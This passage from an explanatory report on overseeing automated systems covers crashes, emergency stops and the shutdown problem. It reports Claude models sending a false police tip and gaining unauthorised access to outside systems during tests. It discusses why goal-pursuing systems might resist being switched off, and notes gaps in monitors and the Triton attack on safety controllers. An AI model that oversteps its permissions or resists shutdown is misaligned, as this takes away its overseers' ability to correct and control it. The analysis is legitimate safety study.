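| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
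| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour.

At detection, the car was about 107 metres away and moving at roughly 20 metres a second. With the same 2.5 seconds and braking as before, an attentive driver would have needed about 82 metres to stop, leaving only about 25 metres to spare. Slowing down without stopping would also have given the pedestrian time to move out of the way. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

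The operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it usually works.

Uber had also made such a lapse more dangerous. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it repeatedly failed to predict the woman's path. The one-second hold on braking was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If the system still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, it slowed gradually and relied on the operator to intervene. She got her first alert about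 four metres before impact.

The Volvo's factory emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with the factory braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

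Uber had a second employee in each car until the autumn of 2017. It removed that person after simplifying the task of recording events, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did, it found that 18 operators had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had reason to know that the problem went beyond one person.

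When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. Under the same assumptions, the lower speed alone reduces the distance an attentive operator needs from about 84 metres to 38.

### Why attentive people also fail

A driver can be watching the road and still fail to take over in time. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the car failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into it while looking straight at it. They had noticed the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so an attention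 monitor would not have flagged most of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced group graded 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists had no need to hurry, so giving overseers more time won't remove the problem.

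A person who rarely does a job may also lose the skill needed to take it over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact. Without the automation, however, the pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures, which are the kinds of mental skills an overseer needs to notice and understand a fault.

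Even a skilled overseer can make a serious mistake when confused about which mode a system is in. In 1992 an Air Inter airliner crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet a minute, a much steeper descent. This kind of mistake is more likely with a robot that looks the same whether it is following its own plan or waiting for manual commands.

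The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but it outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

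The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was better, but adding the person made the results worse when the AI alone was better. A plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which are more like an override than creative work is.

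These experiments are a reason to be careful about letting people overrule a system that usually performs better than they do, and today's systems are much stronger than the ones tested. But the experiments aren't a good argument for removing the override, because most of them measured average performance on many similar cases, while an override is supposed to prevent rare and severe failures. An overseer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having to prevent those failures.

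### What remote staff can do for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis keep people on call to help the cars remotely. *Fleet response* (2024) describes Waymo's system. When a car is unsure, for example about which lanes are closed at a building site, it sends a question and a view of the scene to a remote employee. The employee can answer the question or suggest a lane or path. The car stays in control throughout and can reject the suggestion.

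Waymo's remote employees therefore don't steer the car, and they can't prevent a collision a second away. They are useful when the car is stopped or can wait. Vay, a rental company, does use remote drivers to deliver cars to customers in Las Vegas, but each driver has to watch one car continuously, so Vay loses the main saving of the on-call arrangement.

Workload is the other limit. Suppose one employee serves 20 cars, each car requests help once an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. The employee is busy for 40 minutes of every hour and can usually keep up. If every car requests help three times as often, an hour's requests take two hours to answer. Waymo had a similar surge in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Its cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation first. The company said that the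 surge had created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

A more serious problem arises when a car should request help and doesn't. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that in November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of highway construction zones. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one registers no uncertainty that would trigger a request for help. The whole fleet runs the same software, so other cars may well make the same mistake, as three did here.

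On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order covers both driverless testing and passenger service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

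Waymo says testing with "trained autonomous specialists", employees who sit behind the wheel, will continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The company has thus returned to having people watch the car drive instead of keeping them on call. This is sensible, but the evidence from Tempe and the test track shows that having someone in the seat is not enough.

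Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo also says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The crash figures and the DMV's concern can both be right, because an average over all those miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave around road workers on a freeway, where the company has driven passengers only since November 2025. Human drivers in the US kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison of fatal crashes.

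### Overriding an action nobody has noticed

Software agents can finish a harmful action before anyone knows it has started. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

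WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that on 18 July a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A person approving each submission could have stopped the tip before it reached the police. By September, when the records were read, a person could only report it. The damage was limited because the police system marked the tip as spam, and the department has people review tips before passing them to investigators.

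Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic ended the process that had produced the tip and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing access is indiscriminate, but it prevents actions that no monitor would recognise.

Searching records afterwards can miss incidents, and there can be too many records for a person to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It missed the fourth, from January, because it had left out a set of transcripts that staff identified only in August. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the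 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that works while the model is running. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the software handles the urgent steps, the person can investigate without a deadline. But the monitor covers only the behaviour it was built to recognise, so it might miss a model that is allowed to be online but fills in the wrong form.

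### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human overseer can end up protecting a system's makers instead of the public. She compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the machines that had confused them.

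Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The operator was charged in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet she had a clear view of the road, working controls and a rule against using her phone, so she was not powerless. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. That division of responsibility is fairer than the criminal outcome, because Uber chose the conditions in which a predictable lapse became fatal.

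Human-factors researchers reply that better working conditions can make oversight effective, and some of the measures they propose are well supported. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people took control sooner if they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, were not holding a device, and received a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal or no signal. Limiting workload also helps, because calls wait in a queue while a person handles earlier ones. Frequent false alarms can undo the benefit of a good alert, because people learn to ignore it.

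These measures work only if the overseer has enough time to stop the machine and is allowed to do so without being punished for the lost production. They would not help an operator whose first alert comes 0.2 seconds before impact. A company can check this by staging harmless faults during ordinary shifts and recording how many the overseer stops in time. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a robot's overseers regularly miss staged faults under a normal workload, the company should slow the robot down, assign each overseer fewer machines or add automatic protection before it holds any overseer responsible for a real accident.

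## How does an emergency stop work, and when does it fail?

An overseer who notices a fault in time still needs a control that reliably stops the machine. On an industrial robot, this is usually a red button on a yellow background, and its circuit is far simpler than the software it overrides.

### From the button to the motor

While the warehouse robot is running, a small current flows through a loop that includes the button. Pressing the button forces the electrical contacts apart by direct mechanical action, and a latch keeps them apart until somebody releases it by hand, as Machine Design describes. A safety relay or safety controller detects that the current has stopped and cuts the power to the motors. A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. The robot stops unnecessarily, but the staff learn that the wire is broken. If the button had to send a current to stop the robot,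 the staff might not discover a broken wire until an emergency.

*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) describes several ways to cut the power to a motor. A heavy-duty switch can disconnect the motor's drive from the mains, or the motor from the drive. Another method, pulse blocking, stops the precise, rapid pattern of on-off switching that the drive uses to turn the motor. Without that pattern, the motor can't produce a turning force, but the drive stays connected to the mains, so a technician who opens it could still get a shock.

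None of this should depend on the program that steers the robot, because that program may have crashed or an outsider may have altered it. If the program contains a learned model, nobody can test the model's response to every scene. The next section considers whether such a model might resist being switched off. A stop circuit has few enough parts that an engineer can examine what happens when each one fails. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, notes that safety-related parts of a control system must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest.

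A separate emergency stop system no longer always needs separate wires. In 2002 the US standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, began to allow safety-rated programmable controllers and emergency stop buttons connected through a safety network, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. These save wiring and engineering work, but the stop system then includes software that an attacker might change.

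The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out what the button must achieve. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function without disabling protections such as the release of trapped people. The machine must then stay stopped until somebody resets the control, and the reset must not start it moving. Under the standard, nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. This rule is sensible for a frightened worker but hard to follow with some of the machines discussed below.

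### Three stop categories

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. *Safety of machinery* (2021) combines the standard's 2016 edition with its 2021 amendment.

| Category | What happens to the power | On the warehouse robot | May serve as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The motors go dead, and the robot coasts unless separate brakes engage | Yes |
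| 1 | It stays on during braking, then goes off | The motors slow the robot, then go dead | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on throughout | The motors slow the robot and hold it in place | No |

A Category 0 stop has the fewest parts that can fail, but it isn't always the fastest. A heavy machine with no separate brake may coast a long way. According to a manual hosted by ManualsLib, a robot arm may also swing off its programmed path as each joint brakes as fast as it can.

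Category 1 can stop a machine sooner because the motors help to slow it, but this relies on the drive working. In one version, a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay, and nothing checks that the machine is slowing down. Werner and colleagues warn that the motor could speed up during the delay. If the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres a second and normally brakes in two seconds, the timer might be set to two seconds. If a fault then makes the robot accelerate at 1 metre a second squared, it will have travelled 6 metres instead of the normal 2 when the timer cuts the power, and will be moving at 4 metres a second. A better version monitors the speed and cuts the power as soon as the machine fails to slow down. Werner and colleagues consider this monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum can weigh tonnes and could break loose.

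A category 2 stop is useful when a machine has to hold its exact position, for example while a worker measures a part. It can't serve as an emergency stop because the motors still have power, so a further fault could set them moving.

Cutting the power also doesn't remove the energy of a raised load. If only a motor is holding up a robot's arm, the arm drops when the motor loses power, so it needs a mechanical brake. ISO 13850 therefore allows equipment such as brakes and magnetic clamps to keep working after an emergency stop.

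### Emergency, protective and normal stops

Stop categories describe how a machine stops, but engineers also classify stops by purpose. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls confusing the two classifications a common misconception. A normal stop is the routine end of a job. In a protective stop, a safeguard halts the robot automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects a leg. In an emergency stop, a person sees danger and triggers the stop.

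Robot systems should rely mainly on protective stops, since these don't have to wait for anyone to react. ISO 13850 allows the emergency stop only as an addition to other safeguards. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

A stopped robot may be about to start again. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot struck the worker. An emergency stop would have kept the robot stopped until someone reset it, but that isn't enough for maintenance. The worker should have disconnected the power and locked the switch off so that nobody else could turn the power back on.

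In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself and has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. The revision states requirements for safety functions that the 2011 edition left implicit, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision also divides robots into two classes with different requirements and sets out how to measure stopping time and distance.

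A safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone enters a danger zone, is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Engineers rate how reliably it works. At performance level d, a common rating for robots, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours. If 1,000 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, they accumulate 5 million hours, so the rating allows up to about five dangerous failures a year. Most would cause no injury, because nobody would need the stop at that moment, but they are a reason for operators to test stops regularly.

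The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". This is overdue, since an outsider who can change a speed limit or disable a stop can defeat an otherwise reliable safety function. But the wording leaves out many privacy and data problems, such as a stranger watching through the camera. Part 2 of the standard, also titled *Robotics* (2025), excludes airborne, medical, military and household uses, as well as the hazards that arise when a robot is mounted on a moving platform.

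### How stopping time sets a safe distance

A protective stop works only if the safeguard detects a person far enough from the danger. ISO 13855 explains how to calculate that distance. The current edition is the third, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the basic formula is

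*S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*.

*S* is the separation distance, *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, and *T* is the total time from detection to a safe state. *D* is how far a hand or other body part can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. *Z* covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

The standard's assumed speeds are 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 metres a second for a reaching arm. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop, a walking person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone crossing it, must therefore be at least 0.8 metres plus the two allowances from the danger zone. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.7 seconds, the person covers 1.12 metres, and a curtain placed for the original stopping time may be too close.

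If the machine is also moving, the calculation has to include its travel. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner and safety controller take 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes from 2 metres per second at 1 metre per second squared. It stops after 2.2 seconds and 2.4 metres. In that time, a person walking towards it covers 3.5 metres, so the scanner has to detect them 5.9 metres away, before any allowances. At half the speed, the required detection distance falls to 2.6 metres.

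Stopping a robot with an emergency stop button takes even more room because somebody has to press it. If an overseer takes 2.5 seconds to notice and react, the approaching person walks another 4 metres. On a mobile robot, the button may also be moving away from the person who needs it.

The ISO 13855 formula applies to people aged 14 and over and doesn't account for running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres a second covers 2 metres during a half-second stop. A robot in a shop or a home, where small children may run towards it, therefore needs more protection than the formula gives.

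### Machines that are dangerous without power

A walking robot can fall over when its motors lose power. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops half a metre, the fall releases as much energy as a 17.5-kilogram sack dropped from a metre. A category 1 stop could let the robot crouch before the power goes off, but crouching, like staying balanced under power, relies on motors, sensors and balancing software that may have failed. A reasonable compromise is a simple, separate controller that lowers the robot, with a time limit after which the power goes off anyway. People would still have to stay out of the area where it might fall.

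No published ISO standard covers this problem yet. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of their movement. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled ones. Work on it began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which takes part in the working group. By mid-2026 the standard, listed by ISO under the title *Robotics*, had reached the committee draft stage, in which national bodies comment on the text and can still change it substantially. It excludes robots in homes and public places, and robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part, on installing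 these robots in workplaces, will follow.

A multirotor drone falls if its motors stop in flight. Without air resistance, it would hit the ground at about 31 metres a second after falling 50 metres. Landing or hovering is usually safer, but cutting the motors may be right if the drone is heading for a crowd and the ground below it is empty. The operator therefore has to think about the consequences before choosing. ISO 13850 tries to avoid requiring this, but it exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

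A car in traffic can stop without falling over, but another vehicle may hit it from behind, and it may block an ambulance. Makers of driverless cars therefore often program them to pull over after a fault. This can be disastrous if the car's software misjudges what has happened. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Staying still would have been much safer, but the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

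A surgical robot may stop with its instruments inside the patient, and the surgical team then has to remove them and finish the operation another way. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) examined 10,624 incident reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. In 7.3% of the incidents, the team switched to a method that didn't use the robot. This is a share of reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often operations go wrong, but it suggests that a hospital needs staff who can finish an operation without the robot.

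### Missed stops and false stops

Adding a second sensor can reduce missed dangers or false alarms, depending on how the designer combines the two. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of dangers and triggers a false stop on 2% of harmless occasions, and their errors are independent.

Suppose a robot has two independent stop channels, each of which misses 1% of dangers and triggers falsely 2% of the time. If either channel can stop the robot, the system misses a danger only when both channels miss it, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. It stops falsely when at least one channel triggers falsely, which happens 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of the time. If both channels must trigger to stop the robot, the system misses 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of dangers but stops falsely only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. A third channel allows a majority vote, in which any two channels can stop the robot.

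| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 2% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The choice between the two-channel arrangements depends on the costs of each kind of error. Let *q* be the share of occasions that are dangerous, *H* the harm from a missed danger and *C* the cost of a false stop. Letting either channel stop the robot is better if

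*q* × 0.0198 × *H* > (1 − *q*) × 0.0392 × *C*.

The two decimals are the differences between the arrangements' error rates. If one occasion in a thousand is dangerous, *H* has to be about 2,000 times *C*. Crushing a worker is easily that much worse than delaying a cart. For a drone whose stop control cuts the motors, a false stop could kill someone, so requiring agreement makes more sense.

False stops can also lead to missed dangers later, because they may tempt staff to disable a sensor. If a robot makes 1,000 harmless passes in a shift, the either-channel arrangement halts it about 40 times. The majority vote would halt it about once, which is a good reason to pay for a third channel.

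These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's misses instead come from a shared cause, such as dust that covers both sensors, the either-channel arrangement misses about 0.11% of dangers, roughly eleven times as many as before. Reliability calculations for machine safety therefore have to include such common-cause failures, as the motor manufacturer Kollmorgen explains. Designers can reduce them by using a different technology for each channel, such as a laser scanner and a pressure-sensitive bumper, and giving each channel its own power supply and software.

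The calculation also breaks down against a deliberate opponent, who may be able to disable both channels at once.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers gained access to the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This kind of system is meant to shut a plant down when conditions such as pressure become dangerous, even if the ordinary controls have failed. The attackers used malware, which investigators named Triton, to reprogram some of the safety system's controllers.

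Johnson, Caban and colleagues (2017) investigated the attack for the security company FireEye and described it in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*. The attackers had gained remote access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had three processors that voted, which protects well against one breaking down. But all three processors took their program from the same source, so someone who could change that program could affect all of them.

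The plant shut down when the processors' programs failed a consistency check, which led to the discovery of the attack. FireEye's investigators thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Russian government researcher over the attack, which it said had caused two emergency shutdowns.

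The controllers' fail-safe design may have prevented something much worse, but the plant could not rely on it as a defence, because a more careful attacker might have passed the check. A plant can make such an attack harder by keeping the safety system off its ordinary network and by requiring someone to turn a physical key before anyone can change the program. It also helps to have a last safeguard that uses no software. A pressure relief valve opens under the pressure itself, so an attacker can't reprogram it remotely. On the warehouse robot, a hardwired button and spring-applied brakes offer similar protection.

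### Stopping a robot from a distance

A robot has to check that a remote stop command is genuine and recent, so that nobody can forge one or replay a recorded one. A flaw in the Vision 60 robot dog let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi send its emergency stop command without logging in. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci et al., 2015) also showed that an attacker on the network could make an operation impossible by repeatedly triggering the automatic stop of Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery.

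A stop command doesn't work if it can't reach the robot, so robots are usually designed to keep moving only while they have permission. The control centre sends a signed message several times a second, and the robot stops by itself if the messages stop arriving. IEC 62745, a standard for wireless machine controls, likewise requires an automatic stop when the machine loses a valid signal. The brakes and the timer that detects missing messages have to be on the robot, separate from its main program, so that they still work when the network or the control centre is down.

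The time limit is again a trade-off between missed stops and false ones. Suppose the warehouse robot should receive ten messages a second and brakes after missing five in a row. At 2 metres a second, it travels about 1 metre before it starts to brake and another 2 metres before it stops. If the network loses one message in ten at random, the robot will stop falsely about once every three hours. Waiting for ten missed messages would almost eliminate these false stops, but the robot would travel another metre before stopping. Real interference tends to block many messages in a row, so false stops would be more frequent than these figures suggest.

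Authentication can't prevent someone from jamming the radio signal and stopping the whole fleet. That risk is usually acceptable for warehouse carts, since a stopped cart is much less dangerous than one that nobody can stop. A drone or a car needs a safer response to a lost signal, such as landing or pulling over, and its maker has to test that response without a network connection.

The emergency stop button on the robot itself should work without a password. Someone trapped against a rack can't log in, and a stranger who misuses the button can stop only that robot.

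## Will a learning system accept being switched off?

A hardwired stop works whatever the program is doing, but many learning systems don't have one. A software agent may stop only if it complies with a message telling it to stop. Some robots also depend on their main program to carry out a stop command. Stopping these systems therefore depends on their own behaviour, and a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to keep running.

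### A reason to stay on without a wish to survive

Suppose the warehouse robot's program picks the plan with the best chance of delivering a cart. The robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that a worker will switch it off on the way, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. A plan that also prevented the switch-off would raise this to 95%, so the program would choose that plan without fearing death or being told to protect itself. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

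The argument needs five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal.
2. Switching it off would make that goal less likely.
3. It has information about a possible stop.
4. It can do something that makes the stop less likely.
5. Nothing else it aims at, such as doing what its operators ask, outweighs the benefit.

Current models partly meet the first premise. A language model working as an agent will pursue a task through many steps, though nobody has shown that it maximises a single goal as the robot in the example does. The second premise holds while a task is unfinished. Models easily meet the third, because their training text often describes off switches and an agent can read a notice about its own shutdown. The fourth depends on access. An agent with wide permissions on the computer it runs on may meet this premise, while a robot with a separate stop circuit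 should not.

People disagree about the fifth premise. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that staying on can serve one of a system's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A system that also gives weight to human wishes might do better by its own standards if it shut down. Thorstad adds that the argument is hardest to make for the cases that worry people most, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a system might have.

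Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by counting possible goals. They consider a trained system in a situation unlike any in its training, where one option shuts it down and others lead to states it can revisit. For any reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which shutting down is best, there is another that swaps the score for being off with the score for one of those states. If the system values future rewards almost as much as present ones, staying on is better under the second function, because the system can collect the higher score repeatedly. Both functions fit the training equally well, so if training is equally likely to produce either, the system will favour shutdown at most half the time. The more states it can revisit, the less likely it is to favour shutdown.

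Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce either function. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because its training never included one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems of this kind, that how agents would behave under most rearranged goals reveals little about one particular agent. These are good reasons not to read the theorems as forecasts, but the theorems still show that success on ordinary tasks does not guarantee that a system will accept being stopped.

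### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

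0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4,

and switching off is worth 0. A faultless human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by deferring because the human's choice contains information that it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

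Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below one third. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if *e* is below about 2%.

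| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

A person who errs 5% of the time could therefore correct the first robot but not the second. If the second robot's confidence is justified, little is lost. But if the action really has only an 80% chance of being good, the robot's overconfidence removes the safeguard of human correction, and it gets 4 on average by acting instead of the 7.4 it would have got by deferring.

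A flat error rate is a simplification, because the human in the original model errs more often when little is at stake. Someone who wrongly blocks the +10 action 12% of the time might let the −20 action through only 2% of the time, and deferring to that person would be worth about 7. But some people should not have the switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler being taken to preschool by a driverless car.

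Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

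A robot may also avoid shutdown because it has information the human lacks. For example, its scanner may show that an aisle is clear when a worker, who can't see it, would sensibly order a stop. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the robot shares the human's aims and the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer to the human less.

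The most serious objection is that a robot can be uncertain about how to achieve its goal without doubting the goal itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction while learning what produces it. Such a system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the goal, which was defined wrongly.

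### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system can also learn by trial and error to avoid being stopped, without reasoning about it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, the staff shut the robot down and bring it inside to protect it. A trip outside then earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect its more important job, which the staff did not intend.

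Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't bias what it eventually learns. The system should come to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's choices, not as part of its environment. Interruptions can't always take effect early in learning, because a robot that always halts at the same spot never finds out what lies beyond it. They therefore let the probability that a stop signal takes effect start below one and rise towards one. This makes the scheme unsuitable for an emergency stop, though it is acceptable in a mathematical model of learning.

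Whether a system meets the definition depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* it brings and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × (the value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × (the value of the next action actually taken).

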